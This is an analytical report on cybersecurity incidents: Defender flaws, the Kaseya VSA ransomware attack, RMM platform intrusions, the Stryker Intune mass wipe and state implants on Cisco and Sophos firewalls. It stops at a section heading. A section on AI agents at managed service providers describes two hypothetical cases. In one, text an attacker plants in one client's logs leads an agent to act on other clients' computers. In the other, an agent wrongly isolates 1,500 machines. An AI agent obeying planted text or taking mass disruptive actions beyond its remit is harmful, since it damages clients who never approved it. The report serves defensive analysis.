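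Socura's *Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Suite (CVE-2026-33825, RedSun, UnDefend)* (2026), an alert from a security company, warns that Defender's screen on the affected computer looks "green and healthy" while Defender fails to recognize new threats. The researcher made a more worrying claim, that the central console could also be made to show such a computer as up to date. But nefariousplan (2026), an anonymous security blog, points out that the published code doesn't contain this trick, so the claim about the console is unproven and the evidence covers only the computer's own screen.

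If the claim is true, a SOC that checks only whether each sensor is reporting would count a computer with month-old definitions as protected. Comparing definition versions across the company would normally catch this, but not if the reported versions were false as well.

### One real intrusion

Huntress, a company that monitors customers' computers for attacks, found all three tools in a live intrusion within two weeks of the first release. The intruder had probably entered through a VPN with an employee's stolen credentials. On April 10, four days before Microsoft released a fix for BlueHammer, Defender recognized the intruder's copy as a program meant to exploit Defender itself, then blocked and quarantined it.

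The intruder tried RedSun and UnDefend on April 16. RedSun failed to place its file in the Windows folder. UnDefend may have partly worked, but Huntress's analysts ended its process, which immediately unblocked updates. Nefariousplan calls UnDefend's effect permanent, whereas Huntress found that it lasts only while the program runs. Huntress's account is more convincing because its analysts examined how the tool works and stopped it on a real computer.

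The intruder was also rather clumsy, trying to run UnDefend in an "aggressive" mode that it doesn't have and misspelling the word. A more skilled attacker might have done better, so the failures are weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws were. The incident does show the value of monitoring separate from Defender. Huntress's analysts noticed the intruder's other activity and isolated the affected organization without having to rely on Defender's own report of its health.

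### Patches

Microsoft fixed BlueHammer on April 14 and the other two flaws on May 19, about five weeks after the researcher published RedSun. The version of Defender's main software that fixed BlueHammer was still vulnerable to UnDefend.

| Flaw | Official identifier | Effect | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | CVE-2026-33825 | Full control of the computer | Antimalware Platform 4.18.26030.3011 |
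| RedSun | CVE-2026-41091 | Full control of the computer | Malware Protection Engine 1.1.26040.8 |
| UnDefend | CVE-2026-45498 | Blocks new definitions | Antimalware Platform 4.18.26040.7 |

The BlueHammer version comes from MITRE (2026), and the other two from Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches Exploited UnDefend and RedSun Defender Zero-Days* instead gives the platform version as the fix for both May flaws, so it is safer for an administrator to check both version numbers. Microsoft's advisory for UnDefend doesn't use that name. SecurityWeek cites Fabian Bader, an independent expert on Microsoft's products, for the connection between the name and the advisory.

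Microsoft confirmed that attackers had exploited both May flaws, but it scored UnDefend's severity at only 4.0 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for RedSun. The score is based on what UnDefend does by itself and doesn't account for the benefit to an intruder who blocks updates first and brings in new malware a week later. CISA gave US federal civilian agencies until June 3 to install the fixes for both flaws or stop using the product.

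Defender updates itself by default, so most customers didn't have to do anything. Automatic updates helped Microsoft's customers here, although CrowdStrike's fast updates spread a faulty file in 2024. Microsoft still advises customers to check that the updates have arrived, which seems wise because one of the flaws can stop Defender from loading new definitions.

Computers with Defender disabled were not exploitable, even though its files remained on disk, so the sensor itself created the risk. Disabling it would not be sensible for most companies, since a computer with no protection is open to attacks that are far more common. The May update to the protection engine also fixed a flaw that could let an attacker run code remotely, and in August Microsoft (2026) published an advisory for another flaw in Defender that lets attackers gain greater privileges.

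## The Kaseya attack of 2021 and remote management by service providers

BlueHammer and RedSun give an attacker control of one computer at a time, but a flaw in a remote-management server can expose every computer at dozens of companies. This is because many small businesses hire a managed service provider (MSP) to run their computers, and the provider usually manages all its clients from the same platform. On July 2, 2021, criminals exploited flaws in one such platform, VSA, made by the US company Kaseya. They broke into the servers of fewer than 60 Kaseya customers and through them reached up to about 1,500 other businesses.

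### One platform for many clients

The industry calls VSA and its competitors remote monitoring and management (RMM) platforms. An MSP installs a small program on each computer it looks after, and the program runs commands sent from the MSP's server. A technician can write one task, such as installing a security patch, and run it on every client's computers overnight. Without this automation, a provider with five technicians could hardly maintain 1,500 computers at 60 businesses.

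The client program needs administrator rights to install software, change settings and restart services. According to Sophos' *Kaseya VSA supply chain ransomware attack*, a computer attached to a VSA server performs whatever task the server requests "without question". The program cannot distinguish a technician's tasks from an intruder's.

Kaseya also required customers to exempt VSA's program and its working folders from antivirus scanning, according to Sophos' *Independence Day*. RMM software constantly downloads files and runs scripts, as malware does, so antivirus software might otherwise block ordinary maintenance. But the exemption covers every file in those folders, including any that an attacker puts there.

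### How the attackers used VSA

A researcher at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that finds and reports security flaws, had already discovered several flaws in VSA. DIVD told Kaseya about them on April 6, 87 days before the attack, according to the timeline in *DIVD-2021-00011* (Oudshoorn, 2021). Kaseya fixed some of the flaws in April and May. On June 26 it fixed another, CVE-2021-30116, but only in its own cloud service. Gevers (2021) confirmed in *Kaseya Case Update 2* that the attackers used this flaw. Customers who ran VSA on their own servers still lacked the fix on July 2, and all the customers known to have been hacked were in this group.

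Huntress' *The Hunt to Find Origins of Kaseya's VSA Mass Ransomware Incident* traces the break-in to the VSA server's download page for the client program. If someone sent that page the identifier of a managed computer but no password, the server logged them in. The identifiers were random strings of 15 characters, yet the logs showed no failed guesses, so the attackers must already have had valid ones, though Huntress couldn't establish how they got them. Once logged in, the attackers uploaded files to the server and ran their own code there.

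After that they didn't need another flaw. According to Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details*, they sent out the ransomware using VSA's standard functions, and there was no evidence that anyone had altered VSA's code. Sophos reconstructed what the task did on each computer:

1. It waited for a period that varied between victims. In one case this was 5,693 seconds, or roughly 94 minutes.
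2. It tried to turn off Microsoft Defender's scanning and ransomware protection.
3. It decoded the ransomware installer from a disguised file in VSA's exempted folder, and VSA's client program ran the installer with system-level privileges.
4. The installer started an old but genuine copy of Microsoft's antivirus program, which loaded a malicious file placed beside it. The encryption therefore ran inside a program with Microsoft's signature.

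Huntress saw suspicious tasks as early as 1:09 a.m. Eastern time on the Friday before a holiday weekend. The attackers had scheduled the attack for 12:30 p.m., and at around 2 p.m. Kaseya told customers to switch off their servers. Huntress concluded that an order this late couldn't have reduced the number of managed service providers (MSPs) affected. An MSP that noticed sooner might still have struggled to cancel the task, because the attackers shut off administrators' access to VSA, Kaseya's remote management software, early on, according to a Kaseya notice relayed by DIVD (2021).

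Switching off the servers was sensible, but it also took away the tool MSPs used to patch and repair their clients' computers. Kaseya didn't release a fix for customers' own servers until July 11. In the meantime, CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* advised MSPs' clients to go back to installing patches by hand.

### From one server to dozens of businesses

Kaseya's figures work out to about 25 affected businesses per hacked customer. The number per managed service provider (MSP) was probably higher, because some of those customers were companies managing their own computers. Gately (2021), in *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'*, reported about 50 hacked customers, of which 35 were MSPs. If all 1,500 affected businesses were clients of those 35, the average was about 43 per MSP. CBS News' *Up to 1,500 businesses compromised by latest ransomware attack, Kaseya CEO says*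 describes the typical client as a dentist's office or local restaurant with fewer than 30 employees. Hacking one MSP could therefore disrupt work for up to about 1,300 people.

REvil, the ransomware group behind the attack, claimed to have infected more than a million devices. That looks greatly inflated, since 1,500 businesses with 30 computers each would have only 45,000. The group asked most victims for $45,000 each and offered a key for all of them at $70 million, close to the total for 1,500 separate payments. Kaseya obtained a working key from a third party on July 21 and, in its *Updates Regarding VSA Security Incident* (2021), denied paying for it directly or indirectly.

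The number of victims is uncertain. Sophos found evidence of more than 70 affected MSPs but only about 350 other affected organizations, or about five per MSP. Kaseya had an interest in a low count, and experts quoted in *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (The Star, 2021) suspected that its estimate was too low. *DIVD gives full disclosure in Kaseya case* (Sterk, 2022) put the total at more than 1,500, so Kaseya's figure is better treated as a rough estimate than as an upper limit.

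The attack could have been much larger. DIVD's scans had found over 2,200 VSA servers reachable from the internet, but the attackers hit fewer than 60 Kaseya customers. At 25 businesses per server, an attack on 2,200 servers would have reached 55,000 businesses. One of Huntress's theories is that the attackers first had to break into a computer managed by each server to get a valid identifier, which would have limited how many servers they could attack.

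### Later attacks on remote-management platforms

In early 2024, attackers widely exploited flaws that let them bypass the login on ScreenConnect, a remote-support product from ConnectWise. According to TrendAI's *ScreenConnect abuse*, attackers then shifted toward tricking people into installing genuine ScreenConnect software set up to connect to the attacker. Each installation gives them access to one computer, without going through an MSP. Help Net Security's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026) reports that attackers used legitimate RMM software in 45% of the endpoint incidents Huntress recorded in early 2026, but that figure includes software the attackers installed themselves, so it doesn't measure how often they attacked through MSPs.

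In December 2024, the US Treasury told Congress that intruders it linked to the Chinese state had obtained a key belonging to BeyondTrust, which sells remote-support software. They used the key to get past the service's security, reach Treasury employees' workstations and access unclassified documents. Like Kaseya's typical victim, a far smaller organization, the Treasury depended on an outside company to protect a route into its computers.

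In 2025, ransomware attackers used flaws in SimpleHelp, another remote-support product, to attack a managed service provider (MSP) and its clients. Bradshaw and Neal report in *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP customers* that the attackers stole data and encrypted files at the MSP and at clients that didn't use Sophos' monitoring service. Both work for Sophos, so the comparison also advertises its service, but separate monitoring would plausibly help when attackers control the management platform.

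In the summer of 2026, attackers took over servers running N-central, N-able's remote monitoring and management platform, by getting around the company's earlier fix for a login flaw. According to The Hacker News' *N-able Says Attackers Take Over N-central Servers After Initial Fix Proves Incomplete* (2026), the attackers used one managed service provider's server to reach nine organizations, entering a single computer in each. They also installed hidden connections on clients' computers that kept working after N-able's customers had secured the server.

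In some N-central intrusions, the attackers disabled security software from Microsoft and Sophos, according to Help Net Security's *N-able ships second N-central hotfix as attackers keep exploiting CVE-2026-18577* (2026). The N-central servers often have no EDR sensor because customers treat them as sealed appliances. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit N-able N-central flaw to reach managed endpoints (CVE-2026-18577)* (2026) reports that 55.6% of the reachable servers Huntress checked still lacked the fix on August 3, a day after its release.

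ConnectWise had two incidents in the autumn. In October, intruders used a credential belonging to ConnectWise's Cloud Backup product to get into customers' Microsoft 365 environments. *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the attack affected thousands of ConnectWise's partners, though that may include many who only lost the backup service when ConnectWise suspended it. According to IT Masters Mag's *Ataque a ScreenConnect compromete casi 300 equipos*, Microsoft attributed the attack to the Chinese state-linked group Storm-0940, which used an AI framework to automate password guessing and exploit privileged access.

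On November 11, attackers sent commands through several ScreenConnect consoles and installed their own remote-access software on at least 288 computers at 48 organizations. They reached about a third of these in the first ten minutes and the rest within about 90 minutes. Huntress linked the commands to RMM+, a third-party add-on that bypassed ScreenConnect's accounts, roles and multi-factor authentication. Some versions accepted a blank access key if nobody had set one. The malware carried code for spreading through technicians' sessions. Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks* reports that Huntress hadn't seen this work, although Cybernews' *IT firms and their clients hit* calls the malware a worm, which would mean it spread by itself.

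### AI agents with authority over many clients

MSPs can now connect AI to these platforms. In November 2026, Kaseya's *The Week In Breach News* (2026) announced a workshop on connecting Anthropic's Claude to Datto RMM, another of Kaseya's management products. The announcement doesn't specify whether Claude would only read data or also run tasks on clients' computers.

An MSP or managed security service that gives an AI agent response authority will probably apply one set of rules to most of its clients, because writing separate rules for 60 businesses is a lot of work. As with Blackpoint's agent, the clients may never have chosen or even seen those rules.

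If the provider updates an accounting program overnight on 1,500 computers at 60 clients and its agent mistakes the new version for malware, the agent could isolate all 1,500 before anyone arrives at work. Releasing them by hand, at two minutes each, would take 50 hours. An agent working for only one of those clients would isolate about 25 computers.

Huntress, a managed security company, faced a similar decision during the Kaseya attack. It had made a "vaccine", a harmless text file with the same name as the ransomware installer, apparently meant to stop the real installer from taking its place. Its staff weighed the risks, including the chance that someone would mistake the file for the ransomware, and were confident that it would do no damage. That evening the company sent the file to every online computer it monitored. It could not realistically have obtained every client's permission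 on a holiday weekend. An AI agent with access to the same computers could act within seconds, but isolating a computer is much more disruptive than adding a text file.

Attackers can also use a security company's console to reach its clients. ITPro's *Hackers target MSPs to launch 'supply chain' ransomware attacks* describes an earlier attack in which intruders used the management console of Webroot, an antivirus product, to run code that downloaded malware. An AI agent with access to such a console needs strict separation between clients. If it uses a single account for all of them, text that an attacker plants in one client's logs could lead it to act on another client's computers.

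In its guidance on the Kaseya attack, CISA advises managed service providers to keep clients' data separate and not to share access to their networks. It advises clients to have contracts that cover the security controls the client considers appropriate, logging of the provider's activity, and notice of security incidents on the provider's own systems. The guidance doesn't mention automated response. A client could use the clause on security controls to require a phone call before anyone isolates its server, but a dentist's office probably signs the provider's standard contract. A mistaken isolation also might not count as a security incident, so the provider might have no duty to report it.

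Providers can give clients more say without asking them to write the rules. Help Net Security's *Huntress Managed ESPM discovers remote access tools across Windows endpoints* (2026) describes a Huntress service that blocks unapproved remote-access tools and some risky Windows features. Huntress maintains the rules, but it starts each organization in a learning mode, then previews the blocking, and turns it on when the organization is ready. An MSP could introduce automatic isolation this way, and a client that saw its payroll server in the preview could object before the server was isolated.

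### Countermeasures and their cost

Separate accounts for each client limit what an intruder can do with one stolen password. A small provider with five technicians and 60 clients would need 300 accounts, and would have to create and protect each one and close it when the technician leaves. Separate accounts wouldn't have stopped the Kaseya attack, because the attackers controlled the server that sent the commands, or the November attack on ScreenConnect, because the add-on bypassed user accounts.

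An MSP could also require a second person to approve any task that runs on many computers. The approval would have to happen outside the server, because an intruder who controls the server could otherwise approve the task. Kaseya did something like this as it prepared to restart its cloud service in 2021. According to its *VSA SaaS Startup Guide* (2021), Kaseya deleted all waiting tasks and blocked every managed computer from connecting or running commands until the customer released it. A permanent rule requiring a second approval would be hard for small providers to follow. A one-person MSP has nobody to ask, and a provider with three technicians would need two of them available at night to send an urgent patch.

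A cap on simultaneous actions doesn't need a second person. If each ScreenConnect console had allowed commands to only one computer a minute, and the attackers had used three consoles, they could have reached 30 computers in the first ten minutes instead of about 96. They could still have reached 270 in 90 minutes, so a cap mainly gives somebody time to notice. It would have done little against the N-central attackers, who entered only one computer at each of the nine organizations. Under the same cap, an urgent patch for 1,500 computers would take 25 hours unless the MSP had a safe way to lift the cap.

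Reviewing old add-ons takes much less work and would have been more useful in November. Most of the RMM+ installations Huntress found were legitimate, probably added for a project and left in place. A small provider could list its add-ons and remove the unused ones in an afternoon.

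## The wiping of Stryker's devices in March 2026

A company that runs its own computers can face the same danger as a service provider's clients, because it usually controls all its machines from a single console. On March 11, 2026, intruders disabled laptops, phones and virtual servers at Stryker, a medical-technology company based in Michigan, using a command meant for lost or stolen devices. They sent it through Stryker's own tenant in Intune, Microsoft's device-management product.

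### What Stryker confirmed

Stryker notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission the same day. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed a "global disruption" to the company's Microsoft environment and reported no indication of ransomware or malware. A day later, its *Form 8-K* (2026) added that the attack was disrupting order processing, manufacturing and shipping.

Neither filing mentioned Intune. That detail first came from an anonymous source, who told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Intune to order a remote wipe of all connected devices. On March 16, Stryker (2026) confirmed in a letter signed by its chief executive that the attackers had used Intune to wipe its internal virtual infrastructure, leaving laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable. The company also wrote that nobody had deployed malware to its systems.

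A week later Stryker corrected that last claim. Its March 23 notice in *Customer Updates* (2026) said the intruders had used a malicious file, which couldn't spread, to run commands that hid their activity. *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026), a March 20 letter from Stryker's hired investigators, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, had already reported removing "suspected malicious binaries" and the means the intruders had set up to keep their access. Many early reports were therefore wrong to call this an attack without malware. The malware seems to have helped the intruders hide, while they used Intune to wipe the devices.

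Intune may not account for all the damage. Unit 42 described effects on Stryker's Entra ID environment, servers and workstations, and Stryker hasn't explained how a device-management command disabled virtual servers.

The disruption affected patients indirectly. Stryker said that all its products remained safe to use, and on March 12 it said it did not believe the attack had disrupted its patient-related services. By March 19 it had acknowledged that hospitals had rescheduled some procedures involving personalized implants because of shipping delays. Some hospitals also disconnected from LIFENET, the Stryker system that paramedics use to send heart readings ahead to the emergency room, although Stryker said it was working normally. On April 10, Whooley (2026) reported in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* that the company had restored its operations worldwide and expected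 no material effect on its financial guidance for the year.

### Estimates of the number of devices

A group called Handala claimed responsibility on Telegram. It said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, taken 50 terabytes of data, and forced Stryker's offices in 79 countries to close. Stryker's website lists only 61 countries.

A source gave the news site BleepingComputer a much lower figure of almost 80,000 wiped devices. According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, which relays that account, the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account before wiping the devices. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had taken any data. Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, places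 the wiping between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC, which works out to an average of about 440 devices a minute.

Stryker hasn't published a count, so both figures are unconfirmed. The lower one is easier to believe. For Stryker's 56,000 employees, 80,000 wiped devices would be about 1.4 per person, and 200,000 would be about 3.6. Handala also had a reason to exaggerate, since it posts "proof" of its attacks to intimidate its targets, according to Palo Alto Networks. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* reports that some employees on Reddit saw their devices wiped at around 3:30 a.m. Eastern time (7:30 UTC), which gives the time window some independent support.

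The story of the two administrator accounts comes from the same anonymous source. Stryker hasn't confirmed it or explained how the intruders first got in.

### Attribution to Iran

Handala, which presents itself as a hacktivist group, said it was retaliating for a February 28 missile strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 175 people. Palo Alto Networks, which had recently profiled Handala, assesses that it is one of several online identities maintained by a hacking group affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

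The US government made the same connection on March 19, when it seized four internet domains. According to the Justice Department (2026), the ministry used one of them to claim credit for a "destructive malware attack" on a US-based medical technology firm. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that Handala's website was running again a day later.

The department's announcement is worded with some care, since claiming credit for an attack isn't the same as carrying it out. The National (2026) goes further and reports that the court filings confirm Handala's responsibility. The attribution to the ministry is fairly strong because a government and a security company both support it. However, the company, Palo Alto Networks, also worked for Stryker on the investigation, and neither it nor the government has published the technical evidence from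 Stryker's network.

### How a remote wipe works

Companies want remote wipe because employees lose phones and laptops that hold confidential data. A device enrolled in Intune accepts management commands from Microsoft's cloud service wherever it has an internet connection. When an administrator orders a wipe from the console, Intune passes on the command and the device returns to its factory settings. A milder command, retire, removes the company's data and ends Intune's management of the device. The delete command removes the device's record from Intune.

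According to Microsoft's (2026) advice on securing Intune, Global Administrators and Intune Administrators have broad powers over every enrolled device. A company can also create narrower roles that include only some commands. Intune accepts commands through an API as well as the console, so a short script can repeat one command for every device on a list. It isn't public whether the attackers did this at Stryker.

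An analyst can release an isolated computer with a button, but somebody has to set up a wiped one again, and any files without a backup are gone. Stryker rebuilt affected systems or restored them from backups that predated the intrusion. At half an hour each, 80,000 devices would take 40,000 hours of work, or 250 people working full-time for four weeks.

Employees also reported that their personal phones were wiped. An unnamed employee told the Irish Examiner that this happened to anyone with Outlook on their phone, while Zetter Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* describes the loss of personal devices enrolled in the company's management system. Enrollment is the likelier explanation, since it gives a company control of the whole device. Some companies promise never to erase employees' personal data, but Tom's Hardware points out that this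 is often just a policy and the software can still erase the data. Some employees then couldn't log in to their accounts because the wipe had also removed the second login factor on their phones. A company recovering from such an attack may first have to find another way to identify its staff.

### What security software could have noticed

Sensors can detect disk-wiping malware by signs such as an unfamiliar program overwriting thousands of files. The Stryker wipe used a function already built into the devices, triggered by a service whose commands they were configured to accept. According to a source cited in DCOD's *Microsoft Intune détourné pour effacer 200 000 terminaux Stryker* (2026), the operating system treated the command as legitimate, so it didn't set off the usual security alerts.

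There were probably signs elsewhere. The malicious file was one, though it was meant to hide the intruders. If the anonymous report is right, a new Global Administrator account also appeared shortly before tens of thousands of wipe orders in the middle of the night in the United States. A SOC that monitored its identity and device-management logs could have treated that combination as an emergency.

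Disabling the administrator accounts would have been the useful response, because isolating computers one at a time could never have kept up with the wiping. At 440 devices a minute, another 4,400 would have been wiped while an analyst spent ten minutes investigating. Software could have acted sooner, but only if Stryker had let it disable a Global Administrator, and that authority makes a mistaken or deliberately provoked lockout dangerous.

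Nobody has reported that an AI agent took part in the attack. The case supports the limited conclusion that someone with valid authority over a fleet can do as much damage as destructive malware. Zetter compares the attack with Shamoon, the malware that erased tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. The people behind Shamoon had to write a program to destroy data, while Stryker's attackers could use Intune, which Microsoft maintains. They needed no known flaw in Intune to wipe the devices, although a flaw somewhere else may have helped them get in. The criminals in the Kaseya attack, by contrast, had to exploit flaws in VSA servers that Kaseya's customers ran.

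### Approval by a second administrator

Intune's Multi Admin Approval control holds selected changes until a second administrator approves them. One administrator writes an access policy that names a type of change, such as a device wipe, and the group that may approve it. According to System Center Dudes, a site for IT administrators, a second administrator must also approve the new policy. After that, a device wipe ordered through the console or the API does not run until an approver accepts it.

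CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) gave instructions for the control a year before the attack, and Microsoft promoted new approval features in its February 2026 release. But according to System Center Dudes, Intune administrators did not commonly discuss the control until the Stryker attack.

Stryker has not disclosed in its filings or customer notices whether it used the control, and CISA and Microsoft did not settle the question in the advice they published afterwards. If a single stolen account led to the mass wipe, either Stryker had no approval policy covering wipes or the intruders bypassed it.

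Microsoft published its advice on March 14 without naming Stryker. It recommended requiring approval for wipes, scripts and changes to administrators' roles, and using phishing-resistant logins. It also recommended giving each administrator only the commands and devices their job requires, and granting powerful roles for a limited time. On March 17, *Best Practices* (2026) from Health-ISAC, a body through which healthcare organizations share threat information, called for a second approver on every destructive Intune command. A day later, CISA (2026) urged organizations to adopt Microsoft's recommendations and apply the same principles to other companies' device-management products. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to CISA's alert.

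### What a second approver would have stopped

An approval policy for wipes would have blocked an intruder who controlled only a single Intune Administrator account. Someone at Stryker would have had to approve the request, and a request to wipe thousands of devices overnight should have been easy to refuse.

The intruder at Stryker reportedly had a Global Administrator account. CISA describes the control as requiring approval from a second administrative account, but one person could control both accounts. A Global Administrator can create accounts and change group membership, so an intruder with that role could probably add an account to the approvers and use it to approve the request. This would take longer and leave more traces, which might give a SOC time to react. Limits on which devices an administrator can reach have the same weakness. If each Intune Administrator could manage only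 a tenth of the 80,000 devices, stealing one of their accounts would put 8,000 at risk, but a Global Administrator could still reach them all.

SCCM Rookie's *Intune Multi Admin Approval* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that attackers will turn to scripts or the retire command if only wipes require approval. A script sent through Intune can delete files or disable a computer, much as one sent through live response can. The guide recommends separate approval policies for wiping, retiring and deleting devices, running scripts and installing applications.

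Approval is only one of the steps that the security firm TrustedSec recommends for the first day of hardening, along with removing permanent Global Administrator and Intune Administrator roles and reviewing which applications can send commands through Microsoft's API. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that CISA's recommendations strengthen administrators' access but don't fully address the wider architecture. Tier 0 refers to the systems that control all the others, such as domain controllers, and companies normally guard them most strictly.

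A second approver also slows legitimate work. If a sales representative loses an unlocked laptop, the data stays exposed until a second administrator approves the wipe. Microsoft advises companies to plan who will approve requests during an incident and to document an emergency procedure for bypassing approval, with a review afterwards. That procedure needs at least as much protection as the approval it bypasses, because a later review can't restore devices that an intruder has wiped.

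## State-sponsored attacks on firewalls and VPN gateways

Most state-sponsored intruders prefer to go unnoticed for months, unlike the group that wiped Stryker's devices and announced it on Telegram. Edge devices are a good place to hide. These are firewalls, VPN gateways and similar appliances between an internal network and the internet. A VPN gateway checks remote workers' logins and gives them an encrypted connection to the internal network. SOC software also relies on edge devices for logs and uses them to block traffic.

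### Why intelligence services want edge devices

An edge device has to be exposed to the internet, so an attacker can reach it without tricking an employee. The organization's traffic passes through it, often including passwords, and the machines behind it usually trust it. Cisco's threat research group, Talos (2024), notes that an intruder on such a device can move directly into the organization, reroute or modify traffic, and monitor communications.

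The SOC also has trouble seeing inside edge devices, because vendors sell most of them as sealed appliances on which customers can rarely install an EDR sensor. Analysts therefore depend heavily on the device's own logs.

This interest is long-standing and shared by more than one country. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published files it claimed to have taken from the Equation Group, a hacking group that researchers widely link to the US National Security Agency. According to Cisco (2016), the files included code for attacking its firewalls.

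Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers targeted edge devices and VPNs in 22% of breaches that involved exploiting a software flaw, up from 3% a year earlier. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in about 20% of all breaches, so edge devices and VPNs account for roughly 4% of the total. That share is modest, but Verizon's data covers criminals as well as spies and includes only intrusions that somebody discovered.

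### ArcaneDoor in 2024

In early 2024 a customer contacted Cisco about its Adaptive Security Appliances (ASA), which combine a firewall with a VPN gateway. Cisco's investigation took several months and found more victims, all involving government networks. Cisco Talos disclosed the campaign in April under the name ArcaneDoor. Talos had high confidence that a state was responsible, based on the targets, the attackers' skill and their use of previously unknown flaws, but it didn't name a country. It also couldn't determine how the attackers first got in.

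The attackers used two implants. One, Line Dancer, existed only in the device's memory and ran whatever code they sent it. They used it to copy the firewall's settings, record traffic, switch off logging and open VPN connections without passing the normal login check. If an investigator tried to save the contents of memory for analysis, the device restarted, erasing the implant and the evidence.

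Line Runner was designed to survive restarts. An old ASA feature for loading VPN software at startup would unpack a file with a suitable name and run the script inside. The attackers supplied such a file. The device deleted it after use, so the implant changed the shutdown procedure to put a fresh copy in place each time.

### The return in 2025

In May 2025, several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate new attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. Cisco (2025) attributed the attacks to the ArcaneDoor group with high confidence. The attackers combined two previously unknown flaws to take full control of a firewall without logging in. Cisco released fixes on September 25.

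Those fixes came late for customers, who had not neglected their updates. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), an analysis by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, found that the firmware versions the attackers targeted were fully patched at the time of the investigation.

The new persistent implant, RayInitiator, altered the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. An ordinary upgrade replaced the operating system but not the bootloader, so the implant still ran first and could modify each new version as it loaded. The affected models, released in 2012, lacked Secure Boot, which would have blocked this by checking the digital signatures on startup software before running it.

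RayInitiator then loaded a second implant, Line Viper, which was much better at hiding than its predecessor. Line Viper suppressed only selected log messages, such as those recording when a connection opened and closed, because switching off all logging leaves an obvious gap. Administrators can check the software's integrity by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from the software, with the hash of the genuine version. When an administrator ran this check on the firewall's running code, Line Viper returned the genuine hash.

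### Emergency Directive 25-03

CISA's *ED 25-03*, issued the day Cisco released its fixes, gave US federal civilian agencies until the end of the next day to collect memory dumps from their internet-facing ASA hardware and submit them for analysis. Agencies had to disconnect any compromised device immediately but leave it powered on, presumably to preserve the evidence in memory. They also had to disconnect models whose support ended by September 30, with an exception for critical needs, and report a full inventory by October 2.

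Two of the firewall models that Cisco found compromised had been out of support since August 2022, three years before the directive.

CISA found that some devices agencies had marked as patched were still running vulnerable versions, and in November it published *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025).

The directive's requirements were lighter for Cisco's newer Firepower line. Devices running Firepower Threat Defense software needed updates but no memory dumps. CISA explained that Secure Boot on Firepower would detect the known tampering with startup code. This was reasonable given what was known at the time, and Cisco had also seen no successful attack on models with Secure Boot.

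### Firestarter

However, the attackers had another implant, now known as Firestarter. In April 2026, Cisco (2026) warned that it could remain on seven series of newer firewalls even after customers installed the September fixes. The attackers had got in before customers patched.

According to Cisco Talos, when Firestarter received the signal that an ordinary restart sends to running programs, it saved a copy of itself under a name resembling a log file and added itself to a list of programs that run at startup. Once running again, it restored the original list and deleted the extra copy. Judging from how the implant worked, Secure Boot probably didn't help because the attackers changed this list and not the signed startup code.

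Shutdown and reboot commands don't stop the implant from saving itself, but pulling out the power cord does, because the implant gets no signal and has no time to act. Cisco still recommends erasing and reinstalling the whole system, since cutting the power can corrupt the disk.

Attackers have used Firestarter against at least one US federal agency. SecurityWeek reports that they installed it on the agency's Firepower device before September 25, 2025, and that it survived the cleanup. In March 2026 they used it to get back in without exploiting the original flaws again, according to The Record. They also used inactive accounts that the agency had not deleted.

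CISA updated its directive to federal agencies on April 23. The update also affected cloud services, because FedRAMP (2026), which authorizes them for federal use, gave them six days to complete the required actions and report back.

### Sophos and Pacific Rim

In October 2024, Sophos, which makes both firewalls and EDR software, published *Pacific Rim*, an account of more than five years of attacks that it attributes to groups based in China. The account begins with a 2018 intrusion into a computer that ran a wall-mounted display at Cyberoam, an Indian firewall maker that Sophos had bought.

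In April 2020, attackers used a previously unknown flaw to install data-stealing malware on Sophos firewalls around the world. The US Justice Department charged a Chinese man over the attack in December 2024 and said it had infected about 81,000 devices. Sophos sent out a fix, and firewalls with automatic hotfixes switched on, the default setting, installed it without waiting for an administrator.

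This was probably the only way to fix so many firewalls quickly. Many belonged to organizations with few security staff, and they got the fix even if their firewall administrator was away. But one faulty hotfix could take thousands of organizations offline, a weakness shared by CrowdStrike's update channel.

After consulting lawyers, Sophos also secretly installed its own monitoring software on a small number of firewalls that it believed the attackers controlled. Technical data that Sophos firewalls send to the company had suggested that some devices in the Chinese city of Chengdu belonged to people developing the attacks. The software could collect files and logs, and it did not appear in the firewall's interface. Sophos says the monitoring uncovered tools under development, including malware that infects a firewall's startup code.

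It's hard to feel much sympathy for the targets, and the findings helped Sophos protect its other customers, but there are serious objections. A customer who accepts automatic hotfixes has agreed to repairs, but not obviously to secret surveillance. Sophos also decided alone who counted as an attacker. A legitimate researcher looking for flaws in a firewall they had bought might produce similar data, and would have had no chance to object.

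Once a vendor has shown that it can put hidden software on chosen customers' firewalls, a government could order it to do so for other reasons. An intruder inside the vendor might use the same route, and the Cyberoam intrusion shows that attackers were interested in the vendor's own network. Requiring a court order or outside review for each target would answer some of these objections, but the delay would give the attackers more time.

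The attackers adapted too, moving after 2020 from mass infection to quieter attacks on selected targets, such as government bodies and critical infrastructure. They also tried to stop compromised firewalls from reporting to Sophos.

### Other vendors and the rules on old devices

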